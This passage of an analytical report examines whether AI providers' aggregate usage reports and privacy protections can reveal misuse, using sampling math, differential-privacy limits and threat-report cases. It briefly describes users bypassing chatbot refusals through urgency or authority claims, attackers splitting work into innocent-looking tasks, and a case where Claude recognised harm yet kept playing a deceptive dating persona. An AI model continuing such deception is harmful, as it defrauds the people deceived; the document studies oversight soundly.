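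The main loss is rare detail. Liu and colleagues give a formula for building a keyword list. With five keywords per conversation, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, a word must occur in about 67 conversations to have an even chance of appearing on the list. The chance falls to about one in seven for a word that occurs in 60 conversations, and to about one in 3,000 for a word that occurs in 30. At an epsilon of 0.1, an even chance requires about 540 conversations. Razeghi found the same tendency by inserting artificial records about a known concept. When there were few of these records, they seldom reached the published plan. The report would therefore omit a new kind of harm while it was still small, along with most single offenders.

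Each follow-up question also uses part of the privacy budget, and an investigator who sees something odd in a table normally asks for a finer breakdown, then another. Once the budget for a quarter is used up, the provider must refuse further questions about that quarter or weaken the protection. A regulator would do better to settle its main questions before the first report and keep part of the budget in reserve for surprises.

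## Which traffic the reports leave out

Noise and minimum sizes affect only the conversations that enter an analysis. Before that, the provider chooses the sampling frame, which is the traffic left after all exclusions, from which a study draws its sample. Conversations outside the frame can't affect the published figures, however common they are.

The five main publications have different frames:

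| Publication | Products and plans | Ages | Opt-outs, deleted conversations and banned accounts | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio paper (2024) | Claude.ai on Free and Pro plans | Not stated | Not stated | No breakdown by place |
| Economic Index (June 2026) | Claude chat, Cowork, Claude Code and direct API | Not stated | Not stated | Worldwide, with some comparisons between countries |
| ChatGPT study (2025) | ChatGPT on consumer plans | 18 and over | Probably all excluded | Worldwide |
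| Signals (2026) | ChatGPT on Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, without Codex | 18 and over | All excluded in the first version | Worldwide, but the ranking omits some countries |
| Google's image study (November 2026) | Gemini conversations that used Nano Banana | Not stated | Not stated | Worldwide |

"Not stated" means that the publication's main text gives no rule for such conversations, so they may or may not be in the sample. "Probably" marks an inference, based on OpenAI mentioning no change to the exclusions when it adapted the study's method for Signals.

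Tamkin and colleagues' published results "exclude activity from business customers", meaning Team, Enterprise and API accounts. Anthropic also ran Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations, but only authorised staff could see the results. These runs still excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

### Banned accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report from February 2026, describes a ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user's activity revealed a well-resourced plan for covert influence operations, and OpenAI banned the account. That same month, the company launched Signals, which left out content from "users whose accounts were deactivated or banned". If the ban came before the sampling, nothing the user wrote could appear in Signals' statistics.

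The rule makes sense for economic research, because a study of work shouldn't treat a spam network's output as thousands of people doing marketing. Tamkin and colleagues found the spam network described earlier, as well as accounts that were reselling access to Claude. The rule also covers deactivated accounts, and people who close an account may well expect the company to stop using their messages. The rule does little harm to Signals as published, which has no topic for misuse, but it would cause problems if a regulator asked OpenAI to add one to the same sample.

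Suppose fraud makes up 0.10% of messages every month, and a provider bans the accounts behind half of it before drawing its sample. Even with a perfect classifier, the report would show 0.05%. If better detection lets the provider ban the accounts behind three-quarters of the fraud, the figure falls to 0.025%. A reader would conclude that fraud had halved, although the fraudsters sent as many messages as before.

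The rule can also create a false trend, because investigators keep banning accounts months after the misuse occurred. Suppose fraud made up 0.1% of traffic both last month and a year ago, and investigators have banned the accounts behind half of last month's fraud and nine-tenths of the fraud from a year ago. A provider that calculates both figures today would report 0.01% for the earlier month and 0.05% for the recent one, a fivefold rise even though the actual rate was the same. OpenAI's methodology page does not list when the company applied the rule to each month's data.

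A figure that excludes banned accounts is still useful because it measures the misuse that enforcement has missed so far. A provider that still had the banned accounts' messages could publish the share of traffic that is misuse with and without those accounts, and the difference would show how much misuse it had caught.

It is unclear whether the current version of Signals still excludes banned accounts. For version 3.0, OpenAI replaced the explanation on its methodology page with a link to a data dictionary. The methods overview in the version 1.0 dictionary doesn't mention banned accounts, even though the rule applied to that version, so an omission from a dictionary is weak evidence that the rule was dropped. In June 2026, OpenAI still excluded banned users from a chart of how people's use of ChatGPT grows after they sign up, but the notes to its charts of regional growth mention excluding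 only minors and countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate. Banned accounts may therefore count towards the number of users but not towards the measure of what each user does.

### Exclusions that users control

Signals also left out users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and conversations that users had deleted. These exclusions respect users' wishes, but they also let anyone with something to hide leave the sample by changing a setting or deleting a chat, without having to fool a classifier. Careful professionals presumably opt out too, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the remaining messages contain more or less misuse than the missing ones.

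Anthropic applied a stricter rule to one study in its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. In the study for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic sampled only Claude Code users who had opted in to having their data used to improve Anthropic's models.

The age limit in Signals relies on self-reported age. A 15-year-old who gave a true date of birth is left out, while one who claimed to be 20 is counted as an adult. The tables by age group leave out users who gave no age, but other tables may include them. A ministry would learn almost nothing from these figures about how children use chatbots, and it couldn't assume that they describe only adults.

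Locations are also approximate, because OpenAI estimates them from internet addresses, and an estimate can be wrong when someone uses a virtual private network (VPN). The ranking of countries omits those where OpenAI doesn't operate, so a person in one of them who uses a VPN would add to another country's total.

### Filters applied after sampling

Tucker-Ray and colleagues started with "a random sample of Gemini conversations, worldwide" from 90 days in early 2026. They then reviewed the clusters for recreation and personal expression by hand and kept only those that matched trends they had found in the press, on social media or in blog posts, including internal ones.

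Dropping clusters that nobody has written about suits a study of viral trends, but it removes the ones a safety regulator would most want to see. If teenagers had started making a new kind of degrading picture of their classmates and nobody had written about it, the researchers would have dropped the cluster.

Anthropic also removed material from its pilot, but told the researchers each time and gave a brief reason. It redacted or removed 1.9% of the open-ended clusters in the data for a Stanford group, 3.3% for an Oxford group (not counting the facet it withheld entirely) and 1.8% for METR. The affected clusters in the Stanford data contained 4.3% of the conversations, so on average they were more than twice the size of a typical cluster.

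Some of the pilot's clusters described violations of Anthropic's rules. The company shared the vast majority of these and redacted only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. A consumer sample can therefore show some misuse, but the percentages don't measure how much, because Anthropic also removed clusters for privacy and quality reasons.

### Business traffic and agents

Signals version 3.0 excludes enterprise accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI warns that Signals "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex generated 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June 2026. Agents tend to produce long outputs, so Codex's share of requests is probably lower.

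API use has also grown quickly. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported more than a million business customers. It also found that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working through a problem) through the API had increased 320-fold in a year.

OpenAI's Enterprise Signals series covers some of the missing traffic. OpenAI classified more than 10 million messages from business customers by task and compared adoption across industries. The series measures how intensively companies use AI but has no figures on misuse.

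The Anthropic Economic Index is the most important exception, because it reports chat and Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, separately from the API. Anthropic (2026) says its API traffic comes mostly from businesses. The June edition also reports some results for Claude Code separately, which show that chat is a poor guide to other traffic. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Anthropic also found that its Opus models served 54% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. A regulator worried about what the most capable models can do would therefore learn more from the agent figures than from the chat figures.

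### Traffic that no usage report covers

The Economic Index counts only API traffic "routed directly through Anthropic". Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, and requests made through them appear to be left out. These companies could in principle compile their own reports, but their contracts with customers may limit what they can read.

Little data remains to analyse later when customers have zero-retention agreements. Under the scheme OpenAI previewed for these customers, its systems analyse the content, discard it and keep only narrowly defined signals about any abuse, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. OpenAI could publish totals of these signals, but it could not go back to the conversations to look for a kind of misuse the system had not been set up to detect.

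Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, in which case the developer receives no requests to sample. A company that hosts such a model for others does receive requests, but none of the five publications covers those requests.

There seem to be no public figures from 2026 for the size of any of these three parts, so nobody can say what share of all AI use even a perfect report on consumer chat would cover.

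### One prohibited project by three routes

Suppose a lobbying firm wants to send a planning office 5,000 letters opposing a wind farm, each signed by an invented resident. Anthropic's rules in 2024 prohibited using Claude for lobbying, and other providers would probably object to the invented residents.

If the firm's employees used ordinary ChatGPT accounts, Signals could count the letters as writing, provided the employees had not opted out or deleted their chats and OpenAI had not banned them. At the volumes of mid-2025, however, the chance of even one of the 5,000 letters entering the sample is below 1%. If the employees used Claude instead, the Economic Index could count the letters as documents produced for work. A run of Clio might put them in a cluster about objections to wind farms, which would look like residents taking part in local democracy.

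If the firm had an enterprise contract, the Clio paper, the ChatGPT study and Signals would all leave out the forged letters. OpenAI could still count them as writing in Enterprise Signals, which ranks companies by output per active user, so the letters would make the firm look like a more advanced adopter of AI. If the firm sent its requests to Claude through Anthropic's own API, the Economic Index could include them, but if it used another company's cloud, probably no published report would. Under a zero-retention agreement, at most an alert could remain.

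If the firm downloaded a model and ran it in its own office, no usage report could include the letters, even though the planning office would still receive all 5,000.

The firm might also start on the first route and switch to the third after a ban. OpenAI observed that people behind such operations may use different AI models at different stages. One provider may therefore see the plan and another the letters, and neither could recognise the whole operation.

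This makes a fall in reported misuse hard to interpret. If 1,000 such projects ran on consumer chat services and stricter enforcement drove 600 of them to downloaded models, the services could truthfully report a 60% fall while planning offices received as many forged letters as before. OpenAI's cases show that offenders can combine models, but not how many move to other models when a provider bans them. To detect such a shift, a regulator would need evidence from where the harm occurs, such as planning offices' checks on who signed the letters.

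## Misuse too rare or too well disguised to appear

Misuse can be missing from a report even when the provider samples the right traffic. Some operations are too small to show up in the sample or to meet the minimum size for inclusion, and others look like ordinary use. Anthropic's investigators have caught several operations with Clio, but not with the version that produces shareable reports.

### What Clio caught with its protections off

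The safety version of Clio has no minimum cluster sizes, links its results to accounts, and runs without the auditing model, as Tamkin and colleagues explained. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers may read conversations flagged as breaking the rules. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone because of a cluster.

Besides the search-engine spam described earlier, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were coordinated. In another case, investigators traced heavy traffic from several accounts to people reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it found several of these operations that a search for identical text would have missed.

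Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen harms after it released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Many of the election clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, which its rules prohibited.

Clio's concern scores, which exposed the errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, only partly agreed with the classifiers. Across clusters, the correlation between the average score and the share of flagged conversations was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Agreement on individual conversations may well be lower, because averaging hides many disagreements. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and 60%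 in a cluster about an extremely sexual and violent novel. They also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security. Claude may still have refused the requests in conversations that the classifiers missed.

The spam and role-play clusters were large and came from many accounts, so they might have met the minimum sizes in a shareable report. But a reader would have seen only that people wanted search keywords or explicit stories. Anthropic established the coordination by examining the accounts, which a reader can't do. The resale traffic came from only "several accounts" and would probably have fallen below the minimum.

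### What sampling and minimum sizes remove

The first version of OpenAI's Signals used 100,000 messages a month. In mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT about 75 billion messages a month, so a sample of that size contains one message in 750,000. An operation that sent a million messages a month would contribute an average of 1.3 messages to the sample, and none in about one month in four. Even two messages would be 0.002% of the sample, too few to affect a published percentage. To make up 0.1% of the sample, the operation would have to send about 75 million messages a month.

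A provider could take a much larger sample. Analysing all 100 million conversations in the fraud example would cost about $49,000 a month at Clio's 2024 prices. But the provider would lose the protection that random sampling gives against the attack in *CLIOPATRA*.

Minimum cluster sizes remove more of the rare patterns. In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic sampled about 250,000 conversations for each study and dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. If the minimum were 50 for both, a pattern would have to make up 0.02% of traffic to contribute 50 conversations to the sample on average, and about 0.025% to have a 95% chance of reaching 50. On the chat service in the example, 0.02% is 20,000 conversations a month. The fraud ring's 6,000 letters would contribute about 15 conversations to the sample, so a cluster containing only those letters would be dropped.

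A larger sample would not solve this, because the ring has only 40 accounts. Even if it sent a million letters and the provider analysed every one, a cluster of its letters would still fall short of the 50-account minimum. If Anthropic's planned increase took the minimum to 500, operations more than ten times the size of the ring could also fall short.

Even if there are enough letters to pass the minimum, they must also form a cluster of their own, and Clio might reasonably group them with genuine correspondence from banks.

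### The limit that differential privacy sets

A provider can change its sample size or its reporting minimum. Differential privacy also limits detection, and better analysis cannot remove that limit, because the report must look nearly the same with or without any one person's data.

A regulator might raise an alarm whenever a report has certain features, such as an unusually high count for fraud. The regulator could then raise a false alarm when no offender is present, or miss an offender who is. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proved that differential privacy is equivalent to a set of limits on the rates of these two errors, so no test based on a strongly private report can keep both rates low.

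Suppose the guarantee covers everything one account does. Ignoring the tiny allowance delta, one offender's account can multiply the probability of an alarm by at most e^ε. If the offender has m accounts, imagine adding them to the data one at a time. Each addition can multiply the probability by at most e^ε again, so for all m accounts:

Pr[alarm with the offender present] ≤ e^(m × ε) × Pr[false alarm]

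If epsilon is 1 and a regulator accepts false alarms in 1% of reports, the chance of detecting an offender is at most 2.7% with one account and at most 20% with three. With five accounts, the formula gives 148%, which is no limit. A second inequality in the same theorem still caps detection at 99.3%, but that is too high to matter in practice.

The table gives the highest possible detection rate for two values of epsilon, with false alarms at 1%:

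| Accounts the offender controls | Epsilon of 1 | Epsilon of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 2.7% |
| 40 | Over 99.9% | 55% |

With an epsilon of 0.1, the regulator would miss the 40-account fraud ring at least 45% of the time, even if the report were perfectly designed. Actual detection would usually be much worse than the ceilings in the table. To reach them, the report would need a figure that depended heavily on the offender's accounts and hardly at all on anything else, and nobody can design such a figure without knowing what to look for.

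The same inequality can also be used to test the provider. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026), a paper about releasing network data privately, points out that if a test has lower error rates than the limit allows, that is evidence that the privacy loss is greater than promised. If a regulator could catch half of the offenders who use a single account, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the true epsilon would have to be at least 3.9. A provider that promised an epsilon of 1 would have broken its promise to every user, including Marta. The guarantee treats all accounts alike, so it can't protect her medical questions while exposing a lone offender's plans.

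Many published guarantees protect less than a whole account. Urania's covers one conversation, and Liu and colleagues left protection for whole users as an open problem. In the formula, m then stands for the number of conversations, so at an epsilon of 1 the guarantee no longer usefully limits detection of an offender with five or more conversations. The guarantee in Google's image study, with an epsilon of 0.04, limits detection only for people with up to about 115 conversations. Guarantees that cover less than an account therefore leave more room to detect persistent offenders, but they also give less privacy to everyone who uses the service often.

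A coordinated operation that uses thousands of accounts can still show up under either kind of guarantee, because both are designed to hide individuals and small groups. If 5,000 accounts pursue the same recognisable goal and each account counts once, they add 5,000 to the total, while the noise at an epsilon of 1 usually changes it by no more than 3. A group of that size would also pass most minimum size thresholds.

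### When the conversation itself looks innocent

The calculations so far assume that misuse is recognisable once a conversation is in the sample. Often it isn't, and then a larger sample or a lower minimum makes no difference.

Some requests are harmful only because of facts outside the conversation. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents. Some of the goods had both civilian and military uses, and the manager's briefings described how to get around European trade controls. Anthropic found the case hard to detect because each request seemed mundane. Clio might correctly summarise one of them as "draft an email asking a supplier for a price", which would reveal nothing about the trade controls.

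Users can also lie about their purpose. A model that summarises a conversation relies mostly on what the user has written, so it may record a false purpose as a real one. Suppose 1,000 conversations a month describe a computer attack as an authorised security test, and ten of those descriptions are false. If the number of false descriptions rose to 100, the category would grow to 1,090. A reader would see 9% growth in security testing and might welcome it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio can miss misuse when a user's real intent differs from the one they present to the model.

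In biology, even an honest statement of purpose may not show whether research could contribute to a weapon. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to study venoms and toxins, mainly for medical purposes such as developing new painkillers. The same work could help someone design a weapon. Anthropic also points to the Soviet biological weapons programme, in which most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive research. A facet for intent would have recorded sincere but misleading answers from many of them.

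An operation can be spread over many conversations. Clio summarises each conversation separately, so a project divided among 20 of them may end up in several unrelated clusters. Staff using the safety version can put the parts back together if they came from the same account, but readers of the published version can't. If the parts went to different companies, no single provider can put them back together. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was seeing operations split between companies increasingly often.

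### Testing the argument on documented cases

Providers' threat reports describe real operations in enough detail to ask whether an aggregate report would have shown them, and what did reveal them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that is a good first test because it was serious and well disguised. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security companies, and they divided the attack into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation.

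An aggregate report would probably have counted these tasks as programming or security testing, if it had included them at all. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, which is very few for a large service. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Investigators then needed ten days to map its extent, banning accounts as they found them. A quarterly table of topics doesn't show this pattern of sustained activity.

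The September 2026 report includes nine influence operations, or covert attempts to sway public opinion, that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five each ran from a single Claude account. Three others involved three, four and 29 accounts, and Anthropic gives no total for the ninth. With a minimum of 50 accounts per published cluster, none of the eight operations with a known total could have formed a cluster of its own.

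One person in Bangladesh ran the operation with 29 accounts, using a program to produce invented political news in fixed batches, including at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. The person wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Rotating accounts helped the person evade the limits on each one. Needing extra accounts makes some operations easier to find, but 29 is still far below the minimum that a privacy-conscious provider might choose.

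Two of the nine investigations began with outside tips. INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence, alerted Anthropic to an account producing content for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about an offender who had returned to its service led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that wrote political posts in batches of 50. The Kenyan operator used the same template to advertise shops, so even someone reading the requests might have mistaken the political work for marketing.

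Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection systems and investigations. It rarely names the tools involved, so the safety version of Clio may have helped find some of them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.

The table compares seven cases. Its third column is inferred from Anthropic's descriptions because nobody has published an aggregate report on the same traffic.

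| Case | Known scale | Likely label in an aggregate report | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | About 30 targets | Programming, security testing | Sustained activity |
| Central African radio content | One account | News writing | Outside tip |
| Network of about 70 fake news sites | One account, at least 8,913 articles | News writing and rewriting | Anthropic's investigations in the region |
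| Kenyan political posts | One account | Social media marketing | Tip from OpenAI |
| Deceptive dating apps | 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Companionship and role-play | Not stated |
| Research on making a virus more dangerous | One funding application at first | Scientific grant writing | Safety classifier, then investigators |
| Copying of Claude's abilities by Alibaba-linked operators | Over 151 million exchanges in three months | Programming and reasoning tasks | Probably account data and specialised classifiers |

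The dating apps are the clearest example of misuse that is large in scale but hard to see in a sample. A Chinese company ran more than 20 apps on which most of the "people" were personas played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had been told that the service was fully human. If those messages had gone through consumer ChatGPT accounts in mid-2025, a monthly sample of 100,000 would have included about three of them.

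A larger sample would not have revealed the fraud, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service and no exchange showed the deception or the charges. In a small number of sampled cases, Claude did recognize the harm in its reasoning, for instance when someone disclosed a serious illness, but continued to play the persona. The operators also used other companies' models to suggest replies for human workers and to make pictures, so no single provider's records covered the whole business.

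The Alibaba-linked operation was far larger and would have passed any plausible minimum size. Its requests concerned software engineering, long tasks and other things that genuine customers want. An aggregate report that included them would probably have shown a large increase in programming, which an economist might have mistaken for faster adoption of AI at work. To find such operations, Anthropic looks for irregular account activity and tries to attribute it to an organisation. It has also built classifiers to detect systematic attempts to extract Claude's abilities.

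A small amount of traffic can also do great harm. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used the model to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks. In a usage report, this would have appeared as one account doing software development. Banning the account disrupted further development but did not stop the system, which runs on the customer's own computers with a local AI model.

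In the virus case, a classifier blocked a single request for help with a funding application in May 2026, and the link to a military research institute led Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform had used a zero-retention service to hide content, so much of its traffic would have been missing from any later analysis. An aggregate report would at most have counted the application as scientific writing.

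These cases can't establish what share of all misuse an aggregate report would miss, because Anthropic chose them as notable and novel examples, not typical ones, and they don't include undiscovered operations. Ordinary misuse by many unconnected people who make no effort to hide it would be easier to see in aggregate. But the cases are the kind that governments worry about most, and investigators needed information about accounts, timing or the outside world to understand nearly all of them. Even the provider lacks some of this information. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the content is live, and relies on public research and data from other platforms to learn what happened next.

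### What aggregates can still contribute

A supporter of aggregate reports could reply that the reports are meant to show which problems are common and growing and to help investigators decide where to look, so nobody should expect them to catch individual offenders.

Aggregate reports can reveal some misuse, as the rule-breaking clusters in Anthropic's pilot showed. If thousands of unconnected people use a chatbot for the same prohibited purpose, the protections described above won't hide it.

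Aggregate data on misuse that investigators have already found can be even more informative. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to create offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous offenders now differ from the rest more in how they orchestrate their attacks than in technical skill, which no single incident report could have shown. It updated its classifiers accordingly.

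However, the study describes only the accounts that Anthropic caught. If Anthropic's systems detect malware more easily than other kinds of cyber misuse, the 67.3% figure will overstate how common malware is among all offenders. A regulator could use it to learn about known offenders, but not about offenders in general.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. A government could learn a lot from such a count without reading any conversations. But to make the count, Anthropic had to know which institutions the accounts were associated with, and Clio's published clusters leave that information out.

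Trends can provide leads too. If companionship role-play doubled within two weeks, a provider could check whether the increase came from ordinary users or from a network like the dating apps. Tamkin and colleagues recommend using Clio's output as a starting point that needs further validation. This works best inside the company, where staff have recent results and can trace them to accounts. A regulator who noticed the same increase in a quarterly report might ask about it too late. OpenAI usually keeps API content for no more than 30 days, so the January records would be gone by the time a report on January to March appeared in April.

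Aggregate reports are weak evidence that a kind of misuse did not happen. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio "cannot conclusively prove the *absence* of certain patterns or behaviors", because its own errors or a user's deliberate evasion could hide them. They add that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If Clio samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations and the minimum cluster size is 50, a report without a fraud cluster is compatible with about 25,000 openly fraudulent conversations among the 100 million, even if Clio makes no mistakes. The report sets no upper limit on fraud that looks like ordinary business.

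## Whether an outsider can check the report

A provider can publish figures that are all correct and still give a false picture, because it makes every choice that leads to them. Suppose the chat service with 100 million conversations a month has to report on fraud. At each step it has at least two options that it could defend:

| Choice | Option that shows less fraud | Option that shows more fraud |
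|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the user ask for help with fraud? | Does the text misstate who is writing? |
| Sample | Consumer chats without banned accounts | All traffic, banned accounts included |
| Time window | The week after a large round of bans | The week before it |
| Classifier | One that misses more cases | One that raises more false alarms |
| Minimum group size | 500 accounts | 50 accounts |
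| Redactions | Remove clusters that describe methods | Reword them |
| Publication | When the company has something to announce | Every quarter |

A provider that took every option in the middle column would report very little fraud without stating a false number.

The choice of classifier is especially hard to see from outside. Suppose a provider tries five classifiers whose estimates of fraud are right on average but typically miss by about 20% in either direction. If it publishes the lowest of the five estimates, its figure will be about 23% too low on average, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A team can introduce a similar bias without intending to if it keeps adjusting a classifier until the result looks plausible.

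Disclosure helps with some of these choices. Tucker-Ray and colleagues, all twelve at Google and one in its marketing department, disclosed how they filtered the image requests in their study. Readers can take the filtering into account, but they can't see what the figures would have been with a different filter.

### Distortion, error and planted conversations

A company can deliberately mislead regulators without giving them false data. Meta, which owns Facebook, runs a public library of the advertisements on its services, and Japanese regulators searched it for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) summarises Reuters' findings that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads that came up. Japan did not impose the verification rules that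 Meta had feared, and the company added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, according to the Reuters reporting in Carrier Management (2025). Meta denied that this was theatre for regulators and said the removals were genuine enforcement, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

The regulators saw only real ads, but Meta knew what they were searching for. An AI provider could manipulate a usage report in the same way. If it knew that a regulator counted bank impersonation in the first week of each quarter, it could ban the accounts involved just before that week and leave other fraud alone. The published figure would still be accurate for the week and category it covered.

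An outsider can't tell from one wrong figure whether the provider made an honest mistake or meant to mislead. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of polarisation on Facebook in 2020 during which the company changed its algorithm without notice, and other cases in which errors in shared data undermined published research. Over many reports, however, honest errors should sometimes make the provider look worse, so a long run of errors in its favour would be grounds for suspicion.

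A competitor or campaign group could also mislead the provider by planting conversations to make a topic look more common than it is. Anthropic classes this as a problem of research integrity rather than privacy, and considers it impractical for the same reasons as the attack in *CLIOPATRA*: secret dates and questions, random sampling, minimum cluster sizes and review.

Those reasons are weaker here than they are for privacy. Random sampling protects Marta, but it doesn't stop planted conversations from distorting a percentage, because it removes planted and genuine conversations at the same rate. Reviewers have no reason to remove a planted conversation that looks like an ordinary one. Rare topics are also easy to inflate. If 0.01% of the 100 million conversations concern some kind of harm, 10,000 planted ones would double that share. In a sample of 250,000, the count would rise from about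 25 to about 50, perhaps enough to make a new cluster appear. Doubling a topic's share from 10% to 20% would take 12.5 million planted conversations.

The main obstacle is that the dates and questions are secret, and a regular quarterly series would largely remove that secrecy. Leaving out banned accounts would remove any planted traffic the provider had caught, but also any genuine misuse it had caught.

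### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Letting other people ask the questions is one way to limit a provider's power over the result. In February 2026, Anthropic began its pilot with three groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic believes their studies are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. It chose groups with expertise it lacked, but also ones it already knew and trusted to cope with the problems of a pilot.

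Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped the groups turn their questions into facets that Clio could handle, and the groups revised these one last time after their trial runs on WildChat. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams approved the final versions. Anthropic then drew a separate sample from April and May for each study and ran Clio on its own servers, at its own expense. After the manual review, the groups received cluster descriptions and counts, but no conversations.

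| Group | Sample | Subject | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people and AI share work | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How users feel, and how Claude behaves | 3.3%, plus one whole facet | 3.9% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | Time saved by coding agents | 1.8% | 3.0% |

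The agreements allowed Anthropic to review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. The Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what data to share. The groups had about 60 days to produce first write-ups, and Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described Clio and its methods.

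Shao and colleagues at Stanford found that the user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. When users ran into friction, they actively tried to fix it 78.7% of the time. The group also compared 19 countries using an index of how ready governments are for AI. Claude taught at similar rates everywhere, but users in countries with higher scores more often asked it to explain (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used its output unchanged (−0.46). With only 19 countries, the second correlation barely reached statistical significance.

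One Stanford cluster describes people who used urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority to get past Claude's refusals. Anthropic redacted such workarounds but evidently did not remove the whole subject.

According to Anthropic, Oxford's early results show that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These are associations, so an irritable user may have provoked the disagreement. METR found preliminarily that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. This finding relies on Claude's guesses about how long each task would have taken without AI, which correlated with real completion times in an earlier study of developers.

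Anthropic found that the pilot was slow by its usual standards and took a lot of staff time. The announcement came in August, about six months after the start. Stanford's full paper followed in November, and in early December Anthropic still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished. A regulator that wanted new questions answered every quarter would need a much faster process.

### What the researchers' independence covered

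The three groups independently chose their questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to publish, but they relied on Anthropic for the sample, the computation and the redactions. Shao and colleagues worked from 891 clusters rather than 249,834 conversations, and acknowledged that they could not examine what happened within a conversation.

METR's earlier study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff and estimated that the agent made their tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. If one of the model's time estimates looked odd, METR could go back to the transcript or ask the colleague. It could do neither in the pilot, though it had nearly fifty times as much material.

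Anthropic published the data that the groups received, so outsiders can make some checks. Anthropic's announcement said that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. Shao and colleagues' figure is 56%, but it covers only conversations that contained a task to assess. Because 34% did not, the share of all conversations is about 37%. Similarly, their finding that Claude teaches in 67% of conversations excludes those in which nobody was trying to learn anything. The share of the whole sample is 47%.

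Outsiders can find other discrepancies but not resolve them. Shao and colleagues' figures on who led the work cover 244,959 conversations, 4,875 fewer than the sample, and nobody outside Anthropic can look at the missing ones. Their paper also says Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total. Someone who read only this Stanford paper would conclude that the data contained no misuse, which contradicts Anthropic's account of its redactions.

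### Attested computation

Several technical methods could reduce how much outsiders have to trust the provider. One is attested computation, which runs the analysis inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that the machine's operator can't look into. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program it is running, which outsiders can compare with published code.

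*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes such a system, which Google uses for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. If a user has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts some of their transcripts and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process them. A key service, which also runs in a sealed environment, releases the decryption key only to those programs. A small language model assigns each transcript a topic, another program counts the topics and adds noise, and Google receives only the noisy totals. The published example uses an epsilon of 1.

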